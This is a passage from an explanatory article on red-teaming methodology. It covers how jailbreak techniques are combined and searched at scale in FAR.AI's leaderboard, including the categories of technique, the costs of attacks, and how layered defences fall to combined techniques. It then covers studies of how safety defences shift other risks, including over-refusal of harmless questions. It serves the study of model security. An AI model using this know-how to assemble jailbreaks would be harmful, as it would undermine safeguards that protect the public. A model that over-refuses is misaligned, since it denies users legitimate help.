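Bugnot and colleagues could test every ordered pair of their techniques because they had only twelve. For FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard, published in July 2026, Timm and colleagues started with 67 techniques and let one prompt contain many of them. After they ruled out invalid combinations, more than 100 million remained. Testing each one on four models with all 360 of the study's harmful requests would require at least 144 billion prompts, which would take about four and a half years at a thousand prompts a second.

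Testers can try only a tiny fraction of the combinations, and how they choose that fraction determines what the results can show about coupled flaws.

### Covering every pair

Software engineers face the same problem with programs that have many settings. In combinatorial interaction testing, they make sure that every small group of settings occurs together in some test, without trying every full combination. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, define the coverage of a set of tests *D* as

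$$CC^t(D) = \frac{|D^t|}{|U^t|}$$

*D<sup>t</sup>* is the set of groups of *t* settings that occur together in at least one test, and *U<sup>t</sup>* is the set of valid groups of *t* settings. For pairs, *t* is 2. A covering array is a set of tests that reaches 100% coverage with as few tests as possible.

Suppose the bakery's tester varies the language and form of a request for the spice mix, and who the customer claims to be, with two options for each. That makes eight possible prompts and 12 pairs of settings, but four well-chosen prompts can cover all 12 pairs.

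| Prompt | Language | Form | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | English | Plain question | Stranger |
| 2 | English | Crossword clue | Kitchen worker |
| 3 | Welsh | Plain question | Kitchen worker |
| 4 | Welsh | Crossword clue | Stranger |

The saving grows quickly with the number of techniques. Ten techniques that can each be on or off make 1,024 possible prompts, but six prompts are enough to test every pair in all four on/off combinations. The first prompt uses no techniques, and each technique appears in a different set of three of the other five. Any two techniques therefore appear together at least once, and each appears at least once without the other.

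Each of those five prompts contains six techniques, so a pair that would have worked alone may fail because of the other four, as the interference found by Bugnot and colleagues suggests. The covering array then covers the pair without revealing the flaw. Covering arrays work well when a faulty pair of settings crashes the program whatever the other settings are.

Another difference is that results depend partly on chance. Cody and colleagues point out that machine-learning systems have faults that don't always recur, so testing a combination once may not be enough. A pair of techniques that works on 40% of requests has a 60% chance of failing in a single test.

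### The assumption that a few factors are enough

Covering pairs or triples makes sense only if most failures depend on no more than two or three factors. Good evidence supports this for ordinary software. Cody and colleagues cite earlier work that found a limited number of interactions among components caused nearly all failures.

In *TESTIFAI*, Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) tested a related idea on image and language classifiers. They distorted the inputs in several ways, such as blurring and brightening a picture, and measured how often the classifier still gave the right answer. They then trained a statistical model on the results for inputs with one or two distortions and used it to predict the results for three or four. The model's error on aggregate robustness was below 7%, and the method needed 60% to 80% fewer runs of the classifier.

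That is encouraging, but aggregate robustness is an average over many combinations, so errors on individual combinations can cancel out, and a red-teamer is looking for the exceptions. The distortions also arise without anyone intending harm, whereas an attacker picks techniques to defeat a particular defence.

Cody and colleagues ran an experiment closer to the problem of safety training. They trained a classifier on upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones, describing each image by four coarse features. At a rotation of 45 degrees, the classifier got 49% right when the training images contained every pair of feature values in the test image, and 18% right when at least one pair was new. This fits the argument by Shida and colleagues that a model can learn to handle two things separately and still fail on them together. However, accuracy may have dropped because images with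 a new pair look less like the training images overall. The experiment covered only pairs, so it didn't test whether larger groups matter.

None of this evidence comes from jailbreaks, and layered defences are a reason to doubt that the assumption holds for them. It is weakest for the best-defended models, because an attack may have to defeat several checks at once. Suppose a request must get past a filter on incoming messages, the model's own refusals and a filter on replies. Each check normally lets through 1% of harmful requests, but 80% if the attacker uses the technique that works against it. An attacker who uses two of the three techniques succeeds on 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.01, or about 0.6%, of requests, while one who uses all three succeeds on 51%. A tester who tried every pair of techniques, but never all three together, would see almost every attack fail and might reasonably conclude that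 the model was safe.

### FAR.AI's two pools of combinations

Timm and colleagues sort their 67 techniques by the part each plays in a prompt. The 23 core strategies carry the harmful request and can work as attacks by themselves. The 21 augmentations support the request, for example by giving the model a persona. The 17 transformations change the form of the content, for example by encoding it. The remaining six are follow-ups, fixed messages that the program sends after the model's first reply.

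Most of the techniques come from published papers, public code and online forums. The researchers usually adapted them, because developers patch models against widely circulated prompts, but the mechanism behind a prompt often still works after the patch.

A finished attack, which the researchers call a variant, contains one core strategy, any number of augmentations, at most one transformation and sometimes a follow-up. They allow only one transformation because models often can't parse text that has gone through several.

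They built two pools of variants, each spread roughly evenly over the 23 core strategies. A program assembled 1,000 variants by choosing the other techniques at random for each core strategy. One experienced red-teamer put together another 500, pairing each core strategy with techniques that tend to work in practice.

A covering array for this library would need at least 414 variants to cover all pairs, because each of the 23 core strategies has to occur with each of the 17 transformations and with no transformation. Covering all triples would take at least 2,898 variants, because each of those 414 pairs has to occur with every follow-up and with no follow-up. The random pool of 1,000 variants is large enough for pairs in principle, but random choice repeats some combinations and misses others. If the 17 transformations and the option of none were equally likely, a given core strategy and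 transformation would appear together in about 2.4 variants on average, and about 8% of such pairs would never appear. If the follow-ups were also equally likely, about 71% of the triples made of a core strategy, a transformation and a follow-up would be missing.

### Filtering the variants in three stages

The 360 requests include 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half ask for specific technical content without stating a purpose, and outside experts reviewed these. The other half are less technical and openly harmful.

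To check that the models normally refuse, the researchers sent each of the 360 plain requests ten times and counted a request as answered if any attempt succeeded. Grok 4.5 answered 15, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol answered one each, and Claude Fable 5 answered none. Any large success rate in the main test must therefore come from the techniques.

Running all 1,500 variants on all 360 requests would take 540,000 prompts per model, before any follow-ups. The researchers therefore tested in stages and kept a separate result for each variant, model and domain.

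| Stage | Requests per domain | Successes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 (50%) |
| 2 | 24 others | 12 (50%) |
| 3 | All 72 | 54 (75%) |

A variant that passes the last stage counts as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain. The first stage takes only 60,000 prompts per model and loses few good variants. A variant with a true success rate of 75% has a 97% chance of passing, which requires at least four successes out of eight. A variant with a true rate of 30% still passes about 19% of the time, but the later stages are meant to remove it.

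The saving makes interactions harder to study. Most variants leave the test after eight requests in a domain, so there is little data on weak combinations. A pair that raised the success rate from 2% to 25% would show striking synergy, but it would usually fail the first stage.

### The three judges

Three automated judges, all running on GPT-5.4-mini, score each reply from 0 to 1. The first rates how fully the reply complies with the harmful request, the second how relevant it is to the original goal, and the third how much of the expected harmful content it contains. A reply counts as a success only if it scores at least 0.75 on compliance, 0.75 on relevance and 0.5 on content.

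The relevance score guards against the drift that Liu and colleagues found in heavily rewritten requests. For the content score, the researchers collected ten answers to each request from a jailbroken DeepSeek model and made a checklist of the harmful elements in them. The checklist helps the judge recognise a detailed answer, but the researchers did not check whether the details were correct. A correct answer that took an unusual approach could also get a low score.

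Red-teamers from FAR.AI labelled 600 replies by hand to validate the judges. The judges agreed with 89% of the labels, wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed attacks and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. The miss rate was 33% for biology and 11% for cyberattacks.

These figures were calculated after some replies were relabelled. People and judges initially disagreed on 84 replies. Reviewers relabelled those 84 without seeing the earlier verdicts and agreed with the judges on 18. This probably corrected some human mistakes, but nobody rechecked the 516 replies on which the first labeller and the judges agreed, so the procedure could only raise the measured agreement from its initial 86%.

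The miss rate also depends on how the team chose the sample. Of the 600 replies, 400 came from Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, and the judges had flagged about half of those. Of the 206 they hadn't flagged, 58 (28%) were real jailbreaks. In a search where the judges flag only 20% of replies, unflagged replies make up a much larger share. If 28% of those were real jailbreaks, the judges would miss about 54% of all real jailbreaks.

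Missed jailbreaks can keep an effective variant below the 75% bar. If the judges missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks for every variant, a variant would need a true success rate of about 98% to reach a measured 75%. At biology's miss rate, even a variant that worked on every request would average only 67%. The misses can't be spread that evenly across variants, because ten expert-built variants did pass in biology against Grok 4.3, an earlier model. The misses probably fall mostly on incomplete or borderline replies. Still, the counts of universal jailbreaks are more likely to be too low than too high.

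The other 200 replies in the sample came from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. None of them counted as a jailbreak after the second review, so the judges' miss rate for Claude and GPT models is unknown.

### What the two searches found

The table counts each variant that was universal in at least one domain.

| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, out of 1,000 | 63 (6.3%) | 18 (1.8%) | 0 | 0 |
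| Expert-built, out of 500 | 385 (77.0%) | 231 (46.2%) | 0 | 0 |

Timm and colleagues say that expert-guided variants included roughly ten times as many universal jailbreaks as random ones. The expert's pool was half the size, so the difference per variant is larger. An expert-built variant was 12 times as likely as a random one to be universal against Grok 4.5, and 26 times as likely against Gemini 3.1 Pro.

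Part of that gap comes from the 75% threshold. Suppose success rates vary across variants with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. If the average is 52%, about 6% of variants exceed the threshold, compared with about 77% if the average is 86%. The number of universal variants therefore grows about twelvefold, while the average success rate less than doubles.

The expert's variants also tended to work in more domains. Most universal jailbreaks from the random search worked in only one, while many more of the expert's worked in three or more.

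FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says the cheapest attack on Grok 4.5 extracted harmful information in every domain. This goes further than the technical report, which requires a jailbreak to be universal in only one domain and found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models. The developers also filter biology most heavily. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked more than 80% of the plain biological requests before the model generated anything, but almost none of those about explosives or cyberattacks.

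Filters of this kind can't fully explain the difference between models. Claude Fable 5's filters blocked every plain request in all five domains. GPT-5.6 Sol's filters blocked fewer than 3% of the chemical requests and at most 11% of the explosives requests, yet no universal jailbreak worked there either.

### What zero in 1,000 rules out

Finding nothing in a random sample sets an upper limit on how common universal jailbreaks can be. If a share *q* of all valid variants were universal, the chance of missing them in 1,000 independent draws would be (1 − *q*)<sup>1000</sup>, which falls to 5% when *q* is about 0.3%. So for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the random search rules out a share above 0.3% with 95% confidence.

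The difference from the other two models is therefore real. At Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate of 1.8%, a search of 1,000 variants would almost always find at least one jailbreak. But the result is also compatible with 300,000 undiscovered jailbreaks, which is 0.3% of 100 million variants.

The limit also applies only to variants that the judges would recognise as universal, drawn the way FAR.AI drew them. It gives no assurance about techniques outside the library. The expert's 500 failures add useful evidence because they concentrate on stronger combinations, but they don't yield a similar percentage because they aren't a random sample.

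### What a jailbreak costs to find

The researchers estimate cost in two ways. The simpler is to divide what they spent on the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found, which gives about $58 per jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Multiplying these figures by the number of jailbreaks found gives a total search cost of roughly $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini.

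The other estimate imagines an attacker who needs only one universal jailbreak and stops on finding it. This attacker tries a variant on eight requests, as in the first stage, and confirms the survivors on a larger set:

$$\text{cost} = \bar{c}\,\big[K_1 + \bar{s}\,(K_{\text{stat}} - K_1)\big] \times \frac{|V|}{\sum_v w_v} \times \frac{N_{\text{ind}}}{N_{\text{eff}}}$$

Here *c̄* is the average price of an attempt, *K*<sub>1</sub> is the number of screening requests (eight), and *s̄* is the average chance of passing the screen. *K*<sub>stat</sub> is the number of requests needed to tell a success rate of 85% from one of 75% (103), with a 5% risk of accepting a variant at 75% and an 80% chance of accepting one at 85%. The second factor is the number of variants, |*V*|, divided by the sum of their estimated chances *w<sub>v</sub>* of passing both tests.

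Suppose an attempt costs two cents, 10% of variants survive the screen, and one in 50 variants passes both tests. The average variant takes 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts, or 35 cents. The attacker tries about 50 variants to find one that passes both tests, and spends $17.50.

The last factor raises the price if the successful variants resemble each other. The researchers measure resemblance as the number of techniques two variants share, divided by the number that occur in either, ignoring any technique common to all variants. If variant 1 uses techniques A, B and C, and variant 2 uses A, B and D, the overlap is two out of four, or 0.5. Ten equally successful variants that all overlap by half count as

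$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{10^2}{10 + 90 \times 0.5} \approx 1.8$$

distinct jailbreaks. *N*<sub>ind</sub> is the number without the correction, which is 10, so the estimated cost rises 5.5 times, from $17.50 to about $96.

This correction is useful for preventing readers from counting 385 universal jailbreaks as 385 separate flaws. But it doesn't fit the imagined attacker very well, because someone who draws at random from the same pool finds a working variant equally fast whether the working ones are alike or different. It makes more sense for an attacker with a different pool, who might lack the one idea that works.

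The correction has a further weakness for coupled flaws, because it compares ingredients and ignores how they interact. It would treat variants 1 and 2 as near-duplicates because they share A and B, even though the first might work because of an interaction between A and C, and the second because of one between B and D.

The two methods give the same answer on which model is easier to break but different answers on where each is weakest. In the launch post, cyberattacks are Grok 4.5's cheapest domain, at $24 per jailbreak. Under the second method, cyberattacks cost $206, more than the chemical ($102), radiological and nuclear ($136) or explosives ($164) domains. A developer using these numbers to decide which domain to repair first would get a different answer from each method.

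FAR.AI gives a lower limit of about $14,200 on the average cost of finding a jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The limit is the same for biology on the two weaker models because it depends on how many variants the researchers tried without success. If they had tried twice as many and still failed, it would have roughly doubled. Because the limit is on the average cost, a lucky attacker could spend less, although the technical report presents it as the least an attacker would have to spend.

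The headline claim of a more than hundredfold spread comes from comparing the $58 from the first method with the limit from the second. Using the second method for both figures gives a gap of at least 69-fold for cyberattacks and 139-fold for chemical weapons, so the models still differ enormously. FAR.AI says that all the dollar figures assume an attacker who already has its toolkit.

### Whether the expert found new weaknesses

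Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert's variants did better because they sharpened attacks on weak points that random search already exposes, not because they exploited different flaws. They compared the average success rates of the expert and random pools for each of the five domains on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Across these ten cases, the rank correlation between the pools was 0.93, where 1 would mean that both pools produced the same order.

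This seems right at the level of domains. Random combinations do well in the same domains as the expert's, so a developer can find the weakest areas without hiring an expert. But ten points from two models is a small sample, and the two biology points may account for part of the correlation if heavy filtering lowers the results of both pools in that domain.

The correlation can't show that both pools exploit the same flaws within a domain. Suppose a model has no output filter for cyberattacks. Any combination that persuades the model to answer will then succeed more often there than in a well-filtered domain. The random variants could succeed through one strong technique and the expert's variants through an interaction between two others, and the domains would still rank in the same order. Both pools also draw on the same library and use the core strategies in the same proportions, which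 makes similar results more likely.

The researchers could test for synergy with the data they already have. They could estimate each technique's separate effect from the random pool, use those estimates to predict how well the expert's variants would do, and compare the prediction with the actual result. If the expert only picked the strongest techniques, the prediction would be about right. If the variants did much better than predicted, the expert had probably found techniques that strengthen each other. The answer would still depend on the rule for adding up the effects, as discussed in the previous section.

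### What a technique's average effect hides

Timm and colleagues measure each technique's lift, which is the success rate of random variants that include it minus the rate of those that don't. The random pool suits this calculation because the program chose the techniques independently. In the expert's pool, strong techniques tend to appear together, so a weak one could show high lift just because it was used alongside them.

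The five techniques that the expert favoured most, relative to the random search, all had positive lift. Five that the expert left out had lift near or below zero. The expert evidently judged single techniques well, which may explain much of the difference between the pools even if the techniques had no synergy.

Lift is an average over everything else in the prompt, so it can hide an interaction completely. A technique that raises the success rate from 5% to 65% with one core strategy and does nothing with the other 22 would have a lift of 60 ÷ 23, or 2.6 percentage points, so it would look mildly useful everywhere. A technique that raises the success rate with half of the core strategies and lowers it with the other half could have no lift, much like the user prompt in Litvak's phishing experiment.

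The random pool is too small to break these averages down. A typical pair of core strategy and transformation has 2.4 variants, which yield about 19 replies per domain in the first stage. The previous section's example needed about 330 requests in each of four cells to detect a ten-point interaction. The variants also differ in their augmentations, so a success may come from an augmentation rather than the pair. Two given augmentations probably occur together more often, since one variant can contain several.

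FAR.AI's results do show a different kind of interaction, between techniques and targets. Some techniques had positive lift in every domain on both weaker models, while others helped only in some domains. The researchers didn't tailor the expert's pool to any model or domain, and they expect that doing so would produce still more universal jailbreaks.

A random search is a good way to find pairs of techniques worth putting through a two-by-two test like Litvak's. It can't replace the test, because almost no two of its variants differ by only one technique.

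### The Minimal Standard and the attacks left out

FAR.AI also uses the library to define a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets it if no known or easily discovered jailbreak of the kinds in the library can reliably extract usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. The researchers present it as a minimum requirement, so a model that passes may still be insecure. A model that fails is open to attacks that other developers already know how to stop.

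The main reason is that the test excludes adaptive attacks, which repeatedly revise a prompt based on a particular model's responses. Each follow-up in the library sends the same message whatever the model replied. Timm and colleagues left adaptive attacks out because running such a search for every variant and request would take too many resources. They acknowledge that these attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models, where fixed prompts stop making progress.

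That limits what the zeros mean. If a model has several layers of defence, an adaptive attacker can work on one layer at a time and keep whatever gets past it, while a random search has to find all the right techniques at once. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies reported that testers had found a way to jailbreak every system they examined. The time required for some models had grown from ten minutes to seven hours within six months, so better defences had made attacks much slower but, at least up to late 2025, not impossible.

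The leaderboard's models have also become dated since July. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a separate set of tests, covers newer models and reports the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. In November 2026, that chance was 5.7% for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological weapons on Google's Gemini 4 Neon, and 1.4% for chemical weapons on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

These rates can't be compared with FAR.AI's counts. An average of 1.4% could mean that many attacks each work occasionally, or that 1.4% of attacks work nearly every time and the rest never do. Only the second case would give an attacker a universal jailbreak.

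FAR.AI's counts also leave out how a model responds to harmless requests. A model that refused everything would have no universal jailbreaks and would top the leaderboard. The index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), launched on 1 December, measures both refusals under common adversarial techniques and whether models still answer harmless questions.

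## How treating one risk changes another

Retraining the bakery's chatbot to guard the spice mix could also make it give out customers' email addresses, and a tester who checked only the spice mix would report a success. Meng, Cong and colleagues built CrossRiskEval to find such side effects. The first version of their paper, titled *From Defender to Devil?* and posted in October 2025, reports results for 14 defended models, which are models retrained or edited to reduce one risk. The revised version adds 18 that the researchers trained themselves. They present the work as the first systematic study of these side effects in language models, although *The Tug of War Within* (2024) had already found that fine-tuning a model to be more aware of privacy made it less aware of fairness.

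### A score for each risk

CrossRiskEval describes a model *M* by a risk vector, a list of nine scores in which a higher number always means more risk:

$$\mathbf{R}(M) = [r_1, r_2, \ldots, r_9]$$

The severity vectors in Hu and colleagues' work describe single replies, while this one describes a whole model.

| Category | Dimension | What raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Toxicity | Hateful or abusive language in replies |
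| Safety | Misuse | Failing to refuse harmful instructions |
| Safety | Exaggerated safety | Refusing harmless questions |
| Fairness | Bias recognition | Failing to tell stereotypes from their opposites |
| Fairness | Bias agreement | Agreeing with stereotyped statements |
| Fairness | Bias query | Answering questions that assume a stereotype |
| Privacy | Privacy agreement | Judging privacy dilemmas differently from people |
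| Privacy | Privacy query | Failing to refuse direct requests for private information |
| Privacy | Privacy leakage | Giving real people's email addresses |

The researchers score a model five times with different random seeds, apply a defence, and score it five times again. For each dimension *k* that the defence wasn't meant to change, they calculate the relative change

$$\mathrm{RCR}_k = \frac{\bar r_k^{\,\text{after}} - \bar r_k^{\,\text{before}}}{\bar r_k^{\,\text{before}}} \times 100\%$$

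where the bars denote averages over the five runs. A *t*-test then compares the two sets of runs. If *p* is below 0.05, the change is an increase or a decrease in risk, depending on its sign. Otherwise it is inconclusive. The paper calls a decrease "synergy", but "risk decrease" is clearer, since no two techniques are strengthening each other.

### Results for 32 defended models

The researchers tested 32 defended models. They made 18 by applying six defences, two for each category, to Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. Other teams had released the remaining 14, which have 7 or 13 billion parameters. Each defence leaves six dimensions that it doesn't target, so the 32 models give 192 comparisons. The researchers kept 166, of which 128 (77.1%) showed a significant change.

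| | Researchers' own 18 models | 14 public models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk increases | 42 | 41 | 83 |
| Risk decreases | 37 | 8 | 45 |
| Inconclusive | 18 | 20 | 38 |

Most of the recorded side effects are harmful, but nearly all of that imbalance comes from the public models. The researchers' own 18 models are better controlled, because one team applied the same six defences to the same three starting models. A public model can differ from its starting model in ways other than the defence. Beaver-7B, for example, was trained for helpfulness as well as harmlessness. Defences usually change other risks, but in the researchers' 18 models those risks fell almost as often as they rose.

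Whether treating one risk raises or lowers another also depends on the model. A privacy defence called NPO, which trains a model to avoid certain private text, raised the misuse score of Llama 3.2 1B from 0.37 to 0.50, but lowered it from 0.47 to 0.41 on Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.19 to 0.16 on Gemma 2 2B. Safe Unlearning, which trains a model to lose its answers to harmful questions, reduced agreement with stereotypes on all three models but increased it on the public versions of Mistral and Vicuna.

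Fairness and privacy affect each other unequally. Among the researchers' own models, the average privacy score rose in 15 of 18 comparisons after a fairness defence and fell in three. After a privacy defence, the average fairness score rose in eight of 18, fell in eight and stayed the same in two. These counts ignore statistical significance, and some of the changes are tiny, but the difference between the two sets of counts is large. The same effect appears in a public version of Llama 2 13B, whose failure rate on direct requests for private information rose from 25% to 44% after its makers edited it to remove gender stereotypes.

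Comparing a model's scores for misuse (answering harmful requests) and exaggerated safety (refusing harmless ones) helps to explain how a defence has changed it. If the model becomes more reluctant to answer anything, misuse falls and exaggerated safety rises. The two scores moved in opposite directions in all six of the researchers' own tests of fairness defences, which is consistent with the defences mainly changing how readily the model refuses. Both scores rose in all four public models with fairness defences, so those models had apparently become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

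Some of the public results may be unreliable, though. Taken literally, the scores for the undefended Llama 2 7B mean that it refused 80% of harmless questions and only 31% of harmful ones, which is hard to believe of any model. The classifier that detects refusals probably misread many of its replies. Those scores are the baseline for one of the four fairness-defended models.

### Is it the defence or just more training?

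Extra training of any kind might disturb a model's safeguards. To check this, Meng, Cong and colleagues took four cases where a defence had raised another risk and trained copies of the same models on school mathematics problems, using as much computation as the defence had.

| Model and defence | Risk affected | Change after defence | Change after mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, privacy | Misuse | +35.2% | −5.8% |
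| Llama 3.2 1B, fairness | Privacy agreement | +35.7% | +10.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fairness | Privacy agreement | +19.6% | −12.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B, fairness | Misuse | +56.3% | +19.9% |

In all four cases, the defence raised the risk by more than training on mathematics did, so further training alone can't account for the whole effect. It might account for about a third of the rise on Gemma and a similar share of the fairness defence's effect on Llama 3.2 1B. The researchers chose these cases because the defence had raised the risk in them, which biases the comparison towards a larger effect from the defence. Choosing cases at random would give a fairer estimate of how much ordinary training contributes.

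The defences' side effects don't come from a large general loss of ability, since none of the 18 models lost more than 2.36 percentage points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. They also don't come from the same questions appearing in more than one benchmark, since the researchers compared 15.2 million pairs of test items from the nine benchmarks and found no exact duplicates.

### A leak that direct questions missed

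Mistral 7B refused every direct request for private information, both before Safe Unlearning and in a public version that had gone through this defence. A tester who used only those requests would conclude that the defence had no effect on privacy.

The privacy leakage test uses emails from Enron, an American energy company whose internal messages became public after it collapsed. The tester shows the model some real names with their email addresses, then asks for someone else's address. The model gave the correct address 33.8% of the time before the defence and 54.1% after it, a relative rise of 60.1%.

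One test can miss a change that another reveals. The rise from 33.8% to 54.1% multiplies the odds of a leak by about 2.3. Suppose the defence multiplies the odds of failing on a direct question by the same factor, and that the model originally fails on one in a thousand of them. Its failure rate then rises to 0.23%. The published scores are consistent with a set of 280 direct questions, so the tester should expect about 0.3 failures before the defence and 0.6 after, and finding none in either round would be unsurprising. Zero failures out of 280 can't rule out a true rate of 1%.

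To detect a side effect of a repair, a tester needs a probe that already works some of the time. If a probe always succeeds, its success rate can't rise. This is a reason to repeat real attacks after a repair instead of relying on a checklist of blunt questions that any modern chatbot would refuse.

Probe strength is only part of the explanation. On Llama 3.1 8B, a fairness defence that edits the model's parameters raised failures on direct privacy questions from 46% to 78%, while correct answers in the Enron test stayed at 43%. The direct questions, supposedly the weaker probe, revealed a side effect that the Enron test missed. Direct questions test whether a model declines, while the Enron test measures whether it can produce the right address. A defence can change either without changing the other, so a tester needs more than one kind of probe for each risk.

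It is also unclear what explains the rise on Mistral. There is no obvious way for training on harmful questions to teach a model new email addresses. The defence may have made the model more likely to use what it had memorised, or better at following examples. Many Enron addresses combine a first name and a surname in a standard way, so a model can guess some of them without memorising them. Testing the model on invented employees would show how often it applies this pattern.

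Results for this model also changed between versions of the paper. The original version reported a 52% rise in leakage, a small rise on direct questions, and a doubling of the model's privacy agreement score. In the revised version, the agreement score falls by 27%. Leakage still rises, which is reassuring, but the reversal in the agreement score on the same public model shows how much these measurements can depend on details of the procedure.

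### What the significance tests leave out

If no defence had any side effects, about eight of the 166 comparisons would still be statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers found 128, so chance variation between runs, the only kind the test covers, can't explain the overall result.

All five runs use the same finished model and the same questions, so they capture only the randomness in how the model picks its words. Many of the tests remove this randomness too by making the model always choose the most likely word. On the Enron test, Mistral's score was identical to three decimal places in all five runs. When the runs don't vary, any difference between the before and after scores looks significant, even if it comes from a single reply.

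The choice of questions often causes more error than variation between runs. Llama 3.1 8B failed on 46% of direct privacy questions before any defence. The differences between its five runs imply a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points for the average, while the standard error from drawing a new set of 280 questions could be up to 3 points. Using the same questions before and after the defence removes some of this error, but a proper test would still treat the questions as a sample and check whether the change holds across them.

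The public model Zephyr's score for agreeing with stereotypes rose from 0.253 to 0.256 after a safety defence. The increase is statistically significant on a *t*-test because scores vary so little between runs, but on a set of 1,000 statements it would amount to three more replies that agree with a stereotype. A count of significant changes weights it the same as the 20-point rise in leakage on Mistral.

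The relative change formula causes a separate problem when the starting risk is low. The table shows the effect of the parameter-editing fairness defence on how the researchers' three models answered direct privacy questions.

| Model | Before | After | Relative change | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.4% | 26.3% | +1,014% | +23.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 5.0% | 19.9% | +299% | +14.9 |
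| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.2% | 77.7% | +68% | +31.5 |

The model with the smallest relative change has the largest increase in failures. Someone deciding which model is safe to release would care more about the last column. The relative change is also undefined when the starting score is zero, as it was for direct questions on Mistral. Reporting both scores alongside the change would avoid most of this confusion.

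Neither measure shows whether the side effect would recur if the researchers repeated the defence training. To find out, they would have to apply each defence several times with different training seeds and test every resulting model.

### Neurons that affect two risks

Meng, Cong and colleagues trace some side effects to "conflict-entangled neurons". A neuron is a single unit inside the model whose activity varies with the text, and a conflict-entangled neuron affects two risks in opposite directions. For example, if more activity in a neuron makes biased answers less likely but privacy failures more likely, a defence that increases its activity to reduce bias would also weaken privacy.

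To find these neurons, the researchers raise a neuron's activity in small steps from zero to its usual level, *w̄*, and add up how strongly the probability of a risky answer responds:

$$\mathrm{Att}(n) = \bar w \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(Y \mid X,\, \alpha \bar w)}{\partial w}\, d\alpha$$

*X* is the prompt, *Y* is the risky answer, and *α* runs from 0 to 1. The result is positive if the neuron promotes the answer and negative if it suppresses it. The researchers look for neurons whose results for two risks are large and have opposite signs.

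The original paper showed only a correlation, in that the activity of these neurons usually changed in the direction that would explain the side effect. The revised version adds an experiment in which the researchers took a defended model, restored the pre-defence activity of selected neurons that the two risks share, and measured how much of the side effect disappeared. They did this in seven cases and compared each result with those from 200 random sets of neurons of the same size, from the same layers and with similar activity.

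Resetting the selected neurons reversed between 21.5% and 94.8% of the change, while resetting random ones reversed at most 9%. The difference was significant in six of the seven cases. The largest effect was in Llama 3.2 1B, where 83 of about 131,000 neurons of this type accounted for nearly all of the shift towards misuse after a privacy defence.

This is good evidence that a few neurons account for part of the side effect. But the experiment measured only the probability of certain telltale words, so a full reply could still turn out differently. In three of the seven cases, at least 69% of the change remained, so other parts of the model must contribute too. Resetting a neuron may also undo some of the protection the defence was meant to provide.

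The proposed remedy is to freeze the conflict-entangled neurons while training the defence, so that training can't alter them directly. In five cases, the models with frozen neurons scored within 0.7 points of the undefended models on MMLU and slightly above the models with the ordinary defence. Freezing therefore does little harm to general ability, but MMLU doesn't measure whether the defence still works or whether the side effect has gone. The developer must also know in advance which other risk to guard against, so the method can't address side effects that nobody has thought to measure. Training may also produce the same side effect through neurons that aren't frozen.

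### When one defence follows another

Developers usually apply more than one defence to a model, and a later defence can weaken an earlier one. For example, a privacy update can damage safety training the model received months before. An overview by Aalto University (2026) distinguishes such conflicts between defences from the effect of a single defence on unrelated risks.

Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses at Odds*, tested 144 ordered pairs of defences on six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They measured how much of the first defence's benefit the second one reversed:

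$$\mathrm{RRR} = \frac{S(M_2) - S(M_1)}{S(M_0) - S(M_1)}$$

*S* is the score for the risk that the first defence targets. *M*<sub>0</sub> is the original model, *M*<sub>1</sub> the model after the first defence, and *M*<sub>2</sub> the model after both. If the first defence cuts a bias score from 0.30 to 0.10 and the second raises it to 0.15, the second defence has undone a quarter of the reduction. A negative value means that the second defence reduced the first risk further.

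In 57 of the 144 pairs, the second defence reduced its own target risk but weakened the earlier protection. This happened most often when the first defence targeted fairness (30 of 48 pairs), followed by safety (18 of 48) and privacy (9 of 48).

Much of the damage to fairness came from one safety method, which trains a model to withstand small harmful distortions of its input. It weakened the earlier fairness defence in all 12 tests, which covered two fairness defences and six models, and undid between 19% and 72% of the benefit. Such a consistent result is unlikely to be luck. Many of the other conflicts are less convincing, because the second defence undid less than 5% of the first one's benefit in 19 of the 57, and the researchers trained each pair only once. They describe their counts as a record of what happened in these runs, not an estimate of how often conflicts occur.

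The researchers also examined the models' internal activity in 11 cases. In all eight where the earlier protection weakened, the second defence had pushed this activity against the change made by the first. In the other three, it had pushed in the same direction. The size of the push was a poor predictor of how much protection was lost. One of the weakest pushes accompanied a 70% loss, and a much stronger one accompanied a loss of under 5%.

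The proposed remedy adds a penalty during the second round of training whenever the model's activity moves back in this way. Unlike freezing, it still allows changes that don't oppose the first defence. In six conflicts, the penalty removed the damage completely and kept at least 96.9% of the second defence's benefit. This is a strong result for a simple method, but all six conflicts came from the 11 cases that led to the idea. The next test should be on pairs of defences that weren't used to design the method.

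### Evidence from larger models

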